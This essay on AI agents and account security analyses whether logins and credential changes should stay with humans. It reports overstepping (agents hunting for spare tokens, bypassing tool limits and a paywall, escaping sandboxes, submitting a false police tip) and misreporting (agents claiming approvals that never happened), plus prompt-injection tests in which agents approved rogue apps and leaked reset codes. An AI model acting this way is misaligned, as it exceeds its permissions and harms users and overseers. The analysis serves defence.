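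An investigator needs to know whether to look for a stolen password or a misled agent, because the repairs are different. The owner's name in the log doesn't distinguish the two, though it may be enough to decide who pays for the damage if she is responsible for her agent.

Human-only login can also make it harder to tell from the record who did what, which is a more serious problem for the argument. If the owner logs in, perhaps with her own security key, and the agent then works for an hour, the site's log will show the agent's clicks as hers. To fix attribution, a company has to give the agent its own identity, as AWS recommends, and attach the user's identity to each request.

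For credential changes, a person's involvement does make the record more reliable. If a site requires a fresh touch on a security key before it accepts a new recovery address, a record that the owner made the change is probably true, provided she touched the key herself. Vuppala writes that "the record means nothing" if the agent can click its own approve button.

### Rules attached to the account

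Switching accounts can change the rules that apply to the work. Under the old ChatGPT agent's terms, OpenAI did not train its models on business customers' data by default, while Plus and Pro subscribers' own settings determined whether it trained on theirs. Pro subscribers had 400 messages a month and Plus subscribers had 40. Enterprise administrators decided whether staff could use the agent and which apps it could reach, and could ask OpenAI to block particular websites. If an agent moved a half-finished report from an employee's work account to her personal one, all of her employer's restrictions could stop applying to it, even without a security breach.

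Safeguards can also depend on which account is in use. OpenAI runs a program for vetted security researchers and says its safety filters refuse fewer of their requests, so that they can study malware or look for weaknesses in software. Applicants show a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. From June 1, 2026, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security. Since September 1, members have needed a passkey stored on a physical device, and those without one return to standard access. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* tells organizations to reserve the approved workspace for internal security work, and advises approved users who still get refusals to check that they are in that workspace.

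OpenAI introduced the login requirements to keep attackers out of trusted accounts. It doesn't present them as a control on agents, so applying them to agents is an inference. If one account has looser safeguards, an agent that can choose its account can also choose its safeguards. A hijacked agent could switch accounts on an attacker's behalf, and an overeager one could switch because the other account didn't block its request.

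One objection is that a company should judge the request instead of the account. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, announced a plan to move to request-level checks in most cases. The more OpenAI does this, the less switching accounts will matter for safeguards. But a request to probe a server can look the same whether or not the sender has permission to test it, which may be why OpenAI has since tightened the login rules for its most permissive models. Spending limits and employers' data policies will still be tied to the account.

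Most switches to the wrong account are probably simple mistakes. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* advises users to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong account, but they can do this only if they are watching.

### A dinner plan and a password reset code

OpenAI's help page for the ChatGPT agent gives an example that involves nearly all of these concerns. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check her calendar and recent emails. While researching, the agent finds a planted comment that directs it to fetch a password reset code from her Gmail and send it to a malicious website.

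The agent's access is too broad even before anything goes wrong. It needs a few emails about the dinner, but it can also read messages from every service that sends reset codes to that address. If the user had copied the relevant emails into the chat instead, the agent would have had no code to fetch.

The agent has good reason to visit the page where it reads the comment. Its mistake is following the instructions in the comment. Researchers have measured this failure in signed-in agents, and a login rule does nothing to prevent it.

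When the agent opens the email, the code enters the model's context. The code is a credential, so a credential has been exposed to the model even if the user typed her own password during a takeover that the model couldn't see. Sending the code to the malicious site then exposes it to the attacker. A secure login form would have protected her password but not the code.

Whoever receives the code may be able to set a new password and shut her out, the harm predicted in the persistence argument. But the agent hasn't changed any credential, so it hasn't broken a rule against changing passwords. To cover this case, the rule would have to bar agents from reading reset codes, or the service could stop accepting an emailed code as sufficient proof, as OpenAI does for accounts with Advanced Account Security.

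The logs would be little help, because the mail provider would record the owner's account opening an email and the other service would record a valid code. If the lost account belonged to her employer or had looser safeguards, the attacker would gain its data and permissions as well.

An overeager agent could misuse the same mailbox without an attacker. If a restaurant's login page stopped it, it might use a reset code to get in and finish the booking, much as some coding agents have searched for other credentials after a login failed. A mistaken agent might reset the wrong account. In both cases the owner would probably still control her mailbox and could recover the account, so reset codes are most dangerous when an attacker has hijacked the agent.

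### Which operations have the strongest case

Credential changes have the strongest case for being reserved for the account owner, especially changing a password or recovery address and adding a passkey. A bad change can leave the owner unable to reverse it, and few everyday tasks require one, so she can make these changes herself with little inconvenience. API keys and app approvals vary more. A key that covers one project and expires tomorrow may be safe to delegate, while one that opens the whole account should be reserved, like a passkey. Anthropic's rules for Claude in Chrome differ from this ranking. They forbid Claude to create accounts but let it grant authorizations with the user's permission, although a new account usually puts the owner's existing ones at less risk than a broad new authorization does. Anthropic may have other reasons for the ban, such as preventing spam.

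Signing in comes second. The person should choose which account to open and for how long, but she doesn't have to type the password, because a password manager can enter it with less risk of phishing. Her choice protects her less if the session stays open for unrelated tasks.

In general, the case for reserving a login action for humans is weakest for switching between accounts that are already signed in. Many switches are harmless and easy to reverse, and a prompt for each one would soon become a nuisance. The case is much stronger if the other account has administrator powers, belongs to an employer or has looser safeguards. A product should then treat the switch as a new sign-in, even though the site doesn't require a password. An agent may not be able to tell which accounts carry these risks, but the person can avoid the problem by signing it in to only one account for each task.

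## What can an agent do after a person has signed it in?

Signing an agent in to only one account keeps it out of the others. Inside that account, though, it can usually use every control that its user can, including those that authorize another app, create an API key or change where the site sends password reset messages. Whether the person's login helps prevent such a change depends on what the site checks when it receives the request.

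### What the site can see

A site can't distinguish an agent's clicks in a signed-in session from the user's. Many sites log people out after a period of inactivity, in case they have walked away, but under NIST's rules any activity restarts the timer. An agent's clicks can therefore keep a session open while the user is away, up to the site's overall time limit.

Websites have long had defenses against requests their users did not intend, but these mostly fail when an agent makes the request. In cross-site request forgery, for example, a malicious site makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where she is logged in. The usual defense is for that other site to put a secret value in its own forms and reject any submission without it. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, points out that an agent passes this check because it opens and submits the genuine form, which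 contains the value. Browsers also stop a script on one site from reading another site's pages, but an agent can read instructions on one site and carry them out on another.

Tying the session to a device doesn't help either. NIST describes an emerging method in which the browser proves it holds a cryptographic key, so that a stolen cookie is harder to use elsewhere, but the agent works inside the browser that holds the key. A site can also monitor sessions for signs of fraud and ask for a new login, but an agent may look unusual while doing what its user wants.

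### Approving an app that nobody asked for

Hossen measured how often an agent would give an outsider lasting access to its user's account. The agents ran on browser-use, an open-source program that passes the text of a web page to a model and carries out the clicks the model outputs. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In each attack, the task led the agent to a page with two sentences of misleading text. The text presented a change the user had not requested as part of the work, but did not tell the agent to ignore its task.

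In the consent test, the user asked only for a summary of a page about a billing export. The misleading text led the agent to a consent screen on a separate site, where an app called Billing Export Helper requested access to an account called Billing Workspace. The agent approved the request in all 53 runs, although the screen showed the requested permission as a code containing the word "privileged". In ten of those runs, the screen also included an instruction to review the details before approving. The final reports described the approval as progress on the task.

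The agent had more freedom in the webhook test. A webhook is a web address to which a service automatically sends news of account events. The user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide but didn't name an address. Misleading text in the guide gave an outsider's address, and the agent registered it in all 20 runs. The user had delegated the setup without choosing where her billing data would go.

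Across both tests, the attacks succeeded in all 73 runs. When harmless text replaced the misleading text, the agents never attempted either change in 92 runs. The webhook runs are the cleaner comparison because the harmless webhook guide still linked to the settings page, while the harmless version of the consent test also removed the link to the consent screen.

Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorize a grant. Seven of ten consent attacks still succeeded, compared with ten of ten without the instruction, though with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. One of ten legitimate approvals also failed to go through. The same instruction seemed far more effective on another version of the pages, where only one attack in ten succeeded, but those pages labeled the untrusted text. Seven in ten is the more useful figure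 because attackers don't label their text.

Instructions had uneven effects in other tests too. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) attacked web agents in several ways, including credential phishing and theft of session tokens. A stricter prompt cut the attacks' success rate from 100% to 8% for one model but helped the other models only modestly.

Hossen's 73 out of 73 doesn't show that a signed-in agent will approve whatever a page suggests, because the main tests used only two models, one agent program and one piece of misleading text for each type of change, with five to ten runs for most combinations. The developers of both models have since released stronger ones. In smaller tests, an earlier OpenAI model, gpt-5.4, approved the app in four of ten runs, and in none of ten when the text was less direct and less prominent.

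The tests also ran on a local server that didn't require a login or ask for fresh proof of identity at the consent step. Some real services reuse an open session in the same way, but others would have interrupted the agent.

### Checking the request at the service

Hossen's agents were confused deputies, and the paper's remedy is for the service to compare each requested change with what the user authorized.

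The check starts with a list of the changes that the task authorizes, which someone finalizes before the agent opens any page. An entry for an app names the app and the account it may access, and an entry for a webhook gives the exact address. A request for a summary authorizes no changes, so its list is empty.

The agent then works as usual. When it submits an approval, the service checks its own records, rather than the agent's description, to see which app and account the pending request concerns. It completes the request only if the request is on the list, and otherwise returns an error page. A web page cannot change the list, because the list was complete before the agent read anything.

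Three of Hossen's test cases show how this works. In each, the page leads the agent to approve Billing Export Helper for Billing Workspace.

| Case | What the user asked for | What is on the list | What the service does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Approve Billing Export Helper for Billing Workspace | That app and that account | Completes the request |
| Near miss | Approve Billing Export Helper for Billing Workspace Archive | The same app, but a different account | Rejects it, because the accounts don't match |
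| Forbidden | Summarize a page | Nothing | Rejects it |

In the near-miss case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the request for the wrong account in all five runs. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch and submitted nothing in eight runs. A list that named only the app would have allowed Haiku's requests.

The check did not make the agents more careful. They sent the forbidden request in all 70 attack runs, often retrying after an error, and the service rejected all 103 requests. In 73 other runs, the user had named the change in the task, and every change went through. The perfect rejection rate is unsurprising, because a comparison with an empty list can hardly fail. The more informative result is that two models kept sending requests their users hadn't authorized, so a service can't rely on the agent to stop.

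The misleading text could still reach the user through the agent's report. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the service blocked, the agent listed approving the app as a next step for the user. In two other reports, the agent said the access had been approved when it had not. A user who followed the advice would approve the app herself, and the service would have no reason to block it. Hossen recommends showing users the service's decision directly and treating the agent's summary as if it contained text from the page.

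A service can use this check only if it knows that an agent is controlling the session, which it can't tell from an ordinary cookie. It also needs to receive the list through a channel that web pages can't write to. A company that runs agents on its own software can arrange both, but an outside shop or bank would need the agent vendor's cooperation. For webhooks, the agent's browser could make the comparison itself, because the outgoing request contains the whole address. For app consent, the check depends on the service's record of what is pending.

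The check also protects only the functions that have it, so an attacker may be able to steer the agent to an unprotected function with a similar effect. Hossen's version also confirmed only that the scope of the access matched the service's own record, not that the user had wanted that scope. A real list would have to include the scope, because an app chooses what scope to request, and a user who meant to let it read invoices might find that it could also delete them.

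### Who writes the list for a vague task?

A user who asks an agent to complete any pending setup tasks hasn't named a webhook address. Under Hossen's check, her list is therefore empty, so the service rejects every address, including legitimate ones. To set up the webhook, she has to repeat her request and include the address. The tests don't show how often this would inconvenience users, because every address in the test guides belonged to the attacker.

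The user could write the list of approved addresses, but she may not know the right ones. If she copies the attacker's address from the guide without checking it, she will have approved it. Her employer may be better able to write the list, especially if the company repeatedly connects the same few services and can keep a record of approved addresses. One version of Hossen's check would suit this arrangement because the application that starts the agent supplies the list in a structured form.

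Hossen also tested a version that extracts the list from the user's request automatically, but its fixed patterns recognize only the sentence forms in the tests. A language model could interpret a much wider range of requests, but it would sometimes misread one and either block a change the user wanted or permit one she didn't. The model should receive only the user's request, so that a web page can't influence the list.

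The agent doing the work shouldn't write the list, because it has already read the page by the time it knows the address. It could propose an entry, however. For a vague task, a sensible default is to start with an empty list. When the agent finds an address, it stops and asks the user whether to add it. It could read and summarize without asking, but would need to ask before setting up a webhook. Asking protects the user only if she can recognize the right address or knows where to look it up.

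### Logins the task never needed

Misleading text can also lead an agent to log in somewhere new. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired copies of 80 web pages with 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding information or comparing products. The researchers added text that made logging in seem necessary to continue. The simulated attacker controlled the page but didn't know the user's task or which agent would visit.

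On average across four models, the agents clicked the fake login in 93% of runs and went on to enter private details in 86%. The researchers also ran GPT-4o, one of the four, in three agent programs with different designs, and the attack succeeded in 79% of those runs on average. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave up details less often than the Gemini and Claude models, but their logs showed them leaving forms unfinished, stopping early or returning to the original task, which is a less dependable defense than recognizing the trap.

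GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. The test also made leaks easy, because the researchers put invented private details in the agent's background information. An agent without the password can't type it into a fake page, so these results support keeping passwords away from the model. They don't cover a product in which a person or a password manager handles every login.

In such a product, the same text would probably still lead the agent to treat the login as necessary, so it would pause and ask the user to sign in. A password manager would refuse to fill in her password at the wrong address, but if the text pointed to a genuine site that the task didn't need, she might sign in and give the agent an extra session. Guo and colleagues argue that defenses should consider whether the task requires a login, as well as whether the page looks suspicious. The user can often tell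 whether a login is needed, since she knows that comparing two hotels shouldn't require her email account.

### Asking for proof again

Step-up authentication can require the person to authenticate again after login. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define three levels of assurance. The lowest accepts a single factor, such as a password, and the middle level requires two. The highest requires a cryptographic key that can't leave its device and a second factor, and the person must do something that shows she intends to authenticate.

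These levels determine what a service must ask for before it adds a new way to log in, such as a passkey. NIST requires authentication at the highest level the account currently supports or the highest level at which the new method will be used, whichever is lower:

required level = min(account's highest level, new method's highest level)

Adding a middle-level passkey to an account that already supports two factors therefore requires two factors. If the account has only a password, the password is enough. NIST applies the same rule when someone replaces a forgotten password after proving her identity another way.

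The rule specifies how strong the proof must be, but not how recent. A session normally keeps the authentication level of the login that started it, so a service could argue that an agent already meets the requirement if its user signed in with two factors that morning. NIST uses "step-up authentication" to mean raising a session to a higher level, so someone already at that level wouldn't need to give new proof. A service has to require proof at the time of the change to restore the human step.

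Before accepting a new recovery address, the service must send a code there and receive it back. This confirms that someone can read messages at that address, but not that the account's owner wanted the change. When someone adds a login method or recovers an account, the service must also notify the owner at every contact address on file, though in most cases not postal ones. The notice lets her respond quickly, but it arrives after the change, and she may miss it if the agent manages her inbox.

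GitHub's sudo mode does require proof at the time of the change. GitHub (2013) introduced it so that people would confirm their passwords before dangerous actions without having to type them constantly. Sudo mode now covers recovery codes and both changes in Hossen's tests, authorizing an app and creating a webhook. If an agent on GitHub followed similar misleading text, GitHub would normally require proof before making the change.

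Suppose the owner uses a security key that the agent can't operate, and nobody has passed the check recently. When the agent clicks to authorize an app, GitHub requires the key, and the agent has to stop. The owner requested only a summary, so she can now ask why her key is needed. If she touches it, that would still be weak evidence that she approved this particular app, because intending to authenticate isn't the same as approving a specific action, as Gervais notes in *What proof of human presence must mean*.

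An agent may not need new proof of identity for a protected action if the person recently gave it. Suppose the owner touches her security key at 9:00 to add a webhook on GitHub, using a browser that the agent also controls. GitHub then requires no new proof for two hours, and each protected action restarts that window. If the agent creates an access token at 10:45, the window lasts until 12:45. Another protected action at 12:30 would extend it to 14:30, and the agent could continue this way for the whole working day without the owner touching her key again.

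Other services use shorter windows. The translation platform Crowdin allows five minutes after the user confirms her password, according to Crowdin's *sudo mode*. *Feature #19851*, a proposal for the project-management program Redmine, set a minimum of 15 minutes and, like GitHub, restarted the window with each protected action. Its stated purpose was to limit damage from hijacked sessions.

A shorter window makes the agent less likely to encounter misleading text while the window is open, but an agent can do a lot in five minutes. Hossen's agents had at most 12 steps to find the consent page and approve the app. Asking for proof before every change to a password, recovery address or login key would eliminate the window. People rarely make these changes, so the extra prompts would be little trouble.

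The owner can also avoid the problem by making the change in a separate browser that the agent can't control. GitHub puts a session into sudo mode, not the whole account, so the agent's session should still need its own proof.

GitHub doesn't show the prompt to many company accounts. With Enterprise Managed Users, an employer controls its staff's accounts and employees log in through the company's identity provider, so they have no GitHub credentials with which to answer the prompt. In 2023, GitHub extended the check to the account that sets up the enterprise, which does have a password (*Sudo mode now applies to the administrator account*), but ordinary managed accounts remain exempt. An agent signed in to one of them could add a key or authorize an app without the employee confirming their identity again, unless the employer has blocked the action another way.

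GitHub is now testing a remedy called Proof of Presence, which requires employees to authenticate again with their company's identity provider before a protected action. During the public preview, it works only with Microsoft's Entra ID, and an employer has to turn it on.

### Limiting the session itself

People can also limit the access they give an agent by shortening the session, making it read-only or clearing its cookies afterwards. Read-only access can prevent a bad change during the task, while the other two methods mainly protect the account from later tasks.

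NIST's recommended session time limits depend on the level of assurance. At the lowest level, a session should last no more than 30 days. At the middle level, the limits are 24 hours overall and one hour without activity. At the highest level, they are 12 hours overall and 15 minutes without activity. If a user signed an agent in to her utility account on Monday under the middle-level limits, she would have to sign it in again before it could use the account on Friday.

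Even the shortest of these limits gives an agent plenty of time to approve an app. The inactivity limit does little while the agent is working, because the agent's clicks count as activity. After a session expires, the agent may be able to log in again without the person by clicking a "continue with Google" button, unless the site requires Google to check the user's identity again.

Read-only access would have blocked Hossen's consent attack, because the approval changed the user's account, and it would have been enough for her task, because she wanted only a summary. It would not have worked for the webhook task, which required the agent to change settings. Tasks often involve both reading and making changes, and a user may not know in advance whether hers will require a change.

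Most websites also have no read-only login. A user can sometimes limit an agent to reading by giving it a second, view-only account or by connecting it through an app with read-only scope. Another approach is to filter the requests that leave the agent's browser, and Hossen cites a system that selects the filter according to the task. Hossen also describes a study that replayed the same agent action with broad credentials and with credentials limited to the task. It found that whether the action went through depended on the credentials.

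Reading can do harm by itself, as in the dinner example. Hossen recounts that in 2025 the browser company Brave demonstrated a similar attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. The agent took a one-time password from the user's mailbox and posted it online. Read-only access to the mailbox would not have prevented this. The user would also have had to limit the agent to read-only access on the site where it posted the password, or give it no access to the mailbox.

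Clearing cookies is the easiest of the three and the most limited. It signs the agent out of a site, as in OpenAI's cloud browser, but deletes only the browser's copy of the cookie. If an attacker has already copied the cookie, the site may keep accepting that copy until the session ends. Ending all open sessions as well is safer, where the site allows it.

Clearing every cookie and changing the password do not undo changes the agent has already made. After Hossen's webhook attack, for example, a real service would probably keep sending a user's billing events to the outsider until she found and deleted the webhook in her settings.

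## Does the boundary hold when the agent has a shell, files and email?

An agent that works only in a browser usually reaches a login page before it can enter a new account, and the product can stop it there. Coding agents and general assistants can often also run shell commands, open the user's files and read her email, which may let them get into an account without seeing a login page.

### Authority that needs no login

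A service accepts a request that carries a valid credential, usually without information about how the sender got it. Blocking the login button removes one way for the agent to get a new credential, but every credential already within its reach still works.

A developer's computer tends to hold many saved login credentials. Command-line programs, including Claude Code, store one after the first login. File permissions that keep out other users of the computer don't keep out the agent, because it usually runs under the owner's account, so the operating system treats its commands as the owner's.

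| Source of authority | Why a ban on logging in misses it | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored tokens and keys | Someone issued them earlier | Keeping them off the machine the agent uses |
| Open sessions in a browser or command-line program | The person has already logged in | A separate browser profile, user account or machine |
| Codes and sign-in links in a mailbox | Reading mail is part of the agent's job | A second factor that doesn't pass through the mailbox |
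| Other programs with credentials of their own | The other program supplies the credential | Limits on what that program will do for the agent |
| Tokens that a website gives to every visitor | Nobody logs in at all | Proper checks by the website |

Programs with their own credentials are easy to overlook. A company's release system may publish any code that passes its tests, using a key that no developer sees. An agent allowed to edit the code could then cause a release without holding a release credential, which makes the release system a confused deputy.

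A mailbox is harder to clear of credentials than a folder of old tokens, because new ones keep arriving. An owner could remove the credentials from her computer on Monday and receive a sign-in link by email on Tuesday, which the agent will read with the rest of her mail.

### An expired token and a rule against logging in

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a software package and publish the corrected version to her company's registry, the server her colleagues install it from. She has told the agent never to log in to anything. The agent fixes the bug, but the upload fails with an authentication error because her token expired overnight. The agent should tell her and wait. However, the machine also has a token she made two years ago for administering all of the company's packages, her browser is still signed in to the registry, and the agent can read her work email because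 bug reports arrive there.

An agent may go looking for credentials even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's March 2026 post on Claude Code's auto mode describes an example, adapted from an internal incident log, in which an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began systematically searching the machine for other API tokens instead of asking for permission. Anthropic treats this as overeager behavior. An incident log can't show how common the behavior is.

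"Never log in" is a poor instruction for this situation, because the agent can use the old administrator token without logging in. It only has to attach the token to a request, as it would have done with the first token if that had still worked. It would be better to tell the agent to use only the token supplied for this task, and to stop and ask if that token fails. This also rules out the signed-in browser and any code in the mailbox. If the model complies, the developer doesn't have to think of every other credential in advance.

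Training can make a model more likely to comply, but Anthropic doesn't rely on training alone. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company said that alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend) may not be enough to prevent unintended actions. The company was also fixing or removing training environments that rewarded models for working around tool restrictions.

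### Taking tools away

The developer's company could block the registry's login command, but that wouldn't stop the agent in this example, because it doesn't need to log in. It can still open files and run other programs, so it can find the old token and use it. A second model that reviews the agent's commands might catch the search. Anthropic's reviewer is supposed to catch such searches, but it let through 17% of the 52 overeager actions in a test.

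The agent would have far fewer options if it had no shell and only three tools, for editing the package, running its tests and publishing it. The publishing tool would return the error, and neither it nor the editing tool could search the rest of the machine. But running the tests means running code the agent has just written, and that code can open files like any other program unless the tests run somewhere isolated. Limits on tools can work even when the model has been hijacked, but only if each tool can do no more than its name suggests.

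In several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026), one tool was restricted but the model could get the same result another way. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 had to identify a location from a photograph. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, it tried to consult a local government's property map but had only a restricted ability to click through web pages. The model found access tokens in the site's settings file and requested the map data directly from the server. The site sends that file to every visitor's browser, so the model didn't have to break into anything to get the tokens.

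Several Claude models also used free link shorteners to get around length limits on Anthropic's web-fetching tools, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic had set those limits to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks. The models were apparently just trying to finish their tasks, but they weakened a defense against people who might want to hijack them.

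### Giving the agent less to find

Now suppose the agent works on a separate machine that holds the package's code and one token, which can only publish that package. When the token expires, the agent can find no other credential, so it has to stop, whether it is careful, overeager or controlled by an attacker. This is much better for the developer because the outcome no longer depends on how the model interprets her instruction.

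Whether the boundary holds depends on whoever set up the machine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search through transcripts of recent internal evaluations for signs that models had escaped their sandboxes (isolated environments meant to contain a program). In evaluations run inside Anthropic's sandbox tooling, the company found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources it wasn't supposed to reach. It did find various configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

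Other configuration mistakes had worse results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet. Both the instructions and an isolated environment were supposed to apply, but the isolation failed, which made the instructions' description of the environment false.

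Models sometimes get past a sandbox that is configured as intended. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. In Anthropic's accounts, though, models more often exploit gaps that people left by accident.

An agent can also create such a gap. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Other people's programs and agents may be able to use a token on a shared system, even if they had no access to the engineer's own machine. To keep an environment free of secrets, a company therefore has to check what agents bring into it as well as what was there at the start.

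### What the service can refuse

The registry in the example already helps by rejecting the expired token. Before issuing a new token, it could also require the developer to touch her security key, which the agent can't do.

But if the agent presents the old administrator token, the registry publishes the package, because the token is valid and carries more than enough permission. The developer's colleagues then install a version released with permissions she never meant to give the agent. The registry could prevent this by limiting how long administrator tokens last or by requiring a fresh touch for every release. It can't check whether the sender logged in properly, because the token is the only evidence it has.

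Some services check even less. In one case in the October report, a company researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work when the model needed data that a state agency charged for. The agency's public dashboard gives every visitor a token, and the model used one to query the database without paying. IBTimes UK's *Claude Bypassed a Paywall to Access US Election Data* describes what appears to be the same case, involving aggregate vote counts in Georgia. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that nobody had asked the model to request the token. Claude did not access the voter registration system or change any records.

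The agency evidently relied on visitors to go through the payment page, but its database accepted the token from anyone. A rule against logging in would have had no effect, because the dashboard didn't require an account. The case is minor, since the data was public and the loss was a fee, but it is informative because it happened during a researcher's ordinary work, while many of the other cases came from tests.

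Consent steps can have the same weakness. ITmedia's Japanese article *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* mentions a website that required visitors to accept its terms before using its data. Mythos 5 accepted the terms through an application on the site and then retrieved the data. The terms were meant for a person to accept, but the site could verify only that it had received the expected request.

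### A false tip to the police

Agents can do harm without any credential. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It submitted a tip through the page's form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page hadn't described a suspect.

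News accounts differ on what the model's instructions prohibited. Search Engine Journal lists logging in and sharing personal information, while Mint lists creating accounts and submitting destructive content. Both report that the instructions didn't prohibit submitting forms. The name and contact fields on the tip form were optional, so the model could submit it without an account or anyone's personal details. It could therefore have sent the police a false statement about a killing without breaking the rule about logins.

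The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center. According to the police, Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, about ten weeks after the model sent it. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model seemed to be producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. A login attempt might have triggered a block or an alert, but the model's instructions did not mention anything it had done.

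Adding "don't submit forms" to the instructions would help, but another case in the report suggests it wouldn't be enough. In a separate evaluation, the same model was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. In another test, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, the model went to the real website and submitted the form there.

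An environment without access to live websites would have prevented all of these submissions. Anthropic has since moved some public evaluations to offline versions and rebuilt others so that their tasks don't reach live sites, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. That works for tests, but someone who wants an agent to book a restaurant has to let it submit a form on a live site.

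### How often do models use credentials they find?

Anthropic tested models under deliberately tempting conditions, placing them in a weakened sandbox and giving them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

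| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The results for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 differ by about four scenarios in 1,800, which is too few to matter. The fall from 39% to 3.1% within the Mythos line is large, and it means that a company relying on instructions can make its boundary much stronger or weaker just by changing models. The Mythos 5.2 result is also relevant to ordinary users, because the publicly available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with added safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

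A rate of 3.1% sounds low until an agent runs many times. If it applied independently to every task, the chance of at least one incident in n tasks would be:

1 − (1 − 0.031)ⁿ

That chance passes 50% at 23 tasks and reaches about 96% at 100. In 1,000 tasks, a company should expect around 31 incidents.

Most tasks never put an agent in that position, however. A more realistic estimate multiplies three numbers:

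expected incidents = tasks × share of tasks that tempt the agent × rate at which it gives in

Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks a month, and in one task out of 100 the agent meets an obstacle while a credential it isn't authorized to use is within reach. The company should expect about three incidents a month at Mythos 5.2's rate and 39 at Mythos 5's. The one in 100 is invented, but the calculation is useful because the company has some control over the real figure. It can't retrain the model, but it can remove credentials that the agent doesn't need, and if no unauthorized credentials are within reach, the expected number of incidents is zero.

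The average may also hide big differences between scenarios. Mythos 5.2 might have a small chance of taking the credential in every scenario, or it might take it almost every time in a few kinds of scenario and never in the others. In the second case, a company whose nightly job recreates one of those scenarios could have an incident every night, while most companies would have none.

The test probably overstates how often this happens in normal use. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks had no legitimate solution. The figures also combine credentials with ordinary files. In a report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found some unwanted behaviors in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and said the model was trying to complete the user's task in those cases.

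That figure isn't directly comparable with the 21% that Mythos 5.1 scored in the sandbox, because it covers different behavior and is measured per completion. A completion is a single model output, and a long task can involve hundreds. If a typical task took 100 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could affect up to 1% of tasks. Impossible tasks also occur outside artificial tests. Anthropic says many of the cases in its October report began with unclear or impossible tasks, and an expired token makes a task impossible until someone renews it.

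The 3.1% score could also understate the problem, because a model may be more careful when it suspects a test than when a situation looks real to it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict. The score alone doesn't show whether any such caution outweighs the effect of the artificial temptation.

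Rare incidents are also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic first looked for unauthorized access in about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, in a set of transcripts it had missed where the agent also had internet access. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Four in 481 million isn't a meaningful risk per task, because many of those transcripts didn't involve the internet. The search suggests how much checking a company may need to do before it can say that something hasn't happened.

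### Stronger isolation and its costs

Removing secrets from the agent's reach is the most dependable improvement, since it doesn't rely on the model behaving well. A separate program, such as a credential vault, can hold the registry token and attach it only to permitted requests. The developer first has to find every other secret on her machine, which may take a long time if she has used it for years. Anthropic calls sandboxing the agent safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Someone who struggles to make a sandboxed agent work may be tempted to copy her own token into it.

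A separate browser profile takes almost no effort to set up and keeps the agent's browser out of the user's usual sessions. But an agent with a shell may still be able to open everything that belongs to her account on the computer. Giving the agent its own user account on the same machine protects her files if she sets the permissions correctly. A separate machine gives stronger protection, but she has to pay for it, install the same software twice and move work back and forth. She could also copy a secret by mistake in any transfer, for instance in a project's settings file.

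Narrow, short-lived tokens limit the damage when isolation fails. An agent that misuses a one-hour token for a single package can affect only that package, and for no more than an hour, while the old administrator token could affect every package for as long as the company left it active. But short-lived tokens expire during long tasks, causing the kind of error that led Anthropic's agent to go searching. A separate service can renew them automatically, although the short lifetime achieves very little if the agent can reach the credential used for renewal. Narrow permissions cause similar errors because someone has to predict what the task will need, and each permission they miss produces another refusal for the agent to work around.

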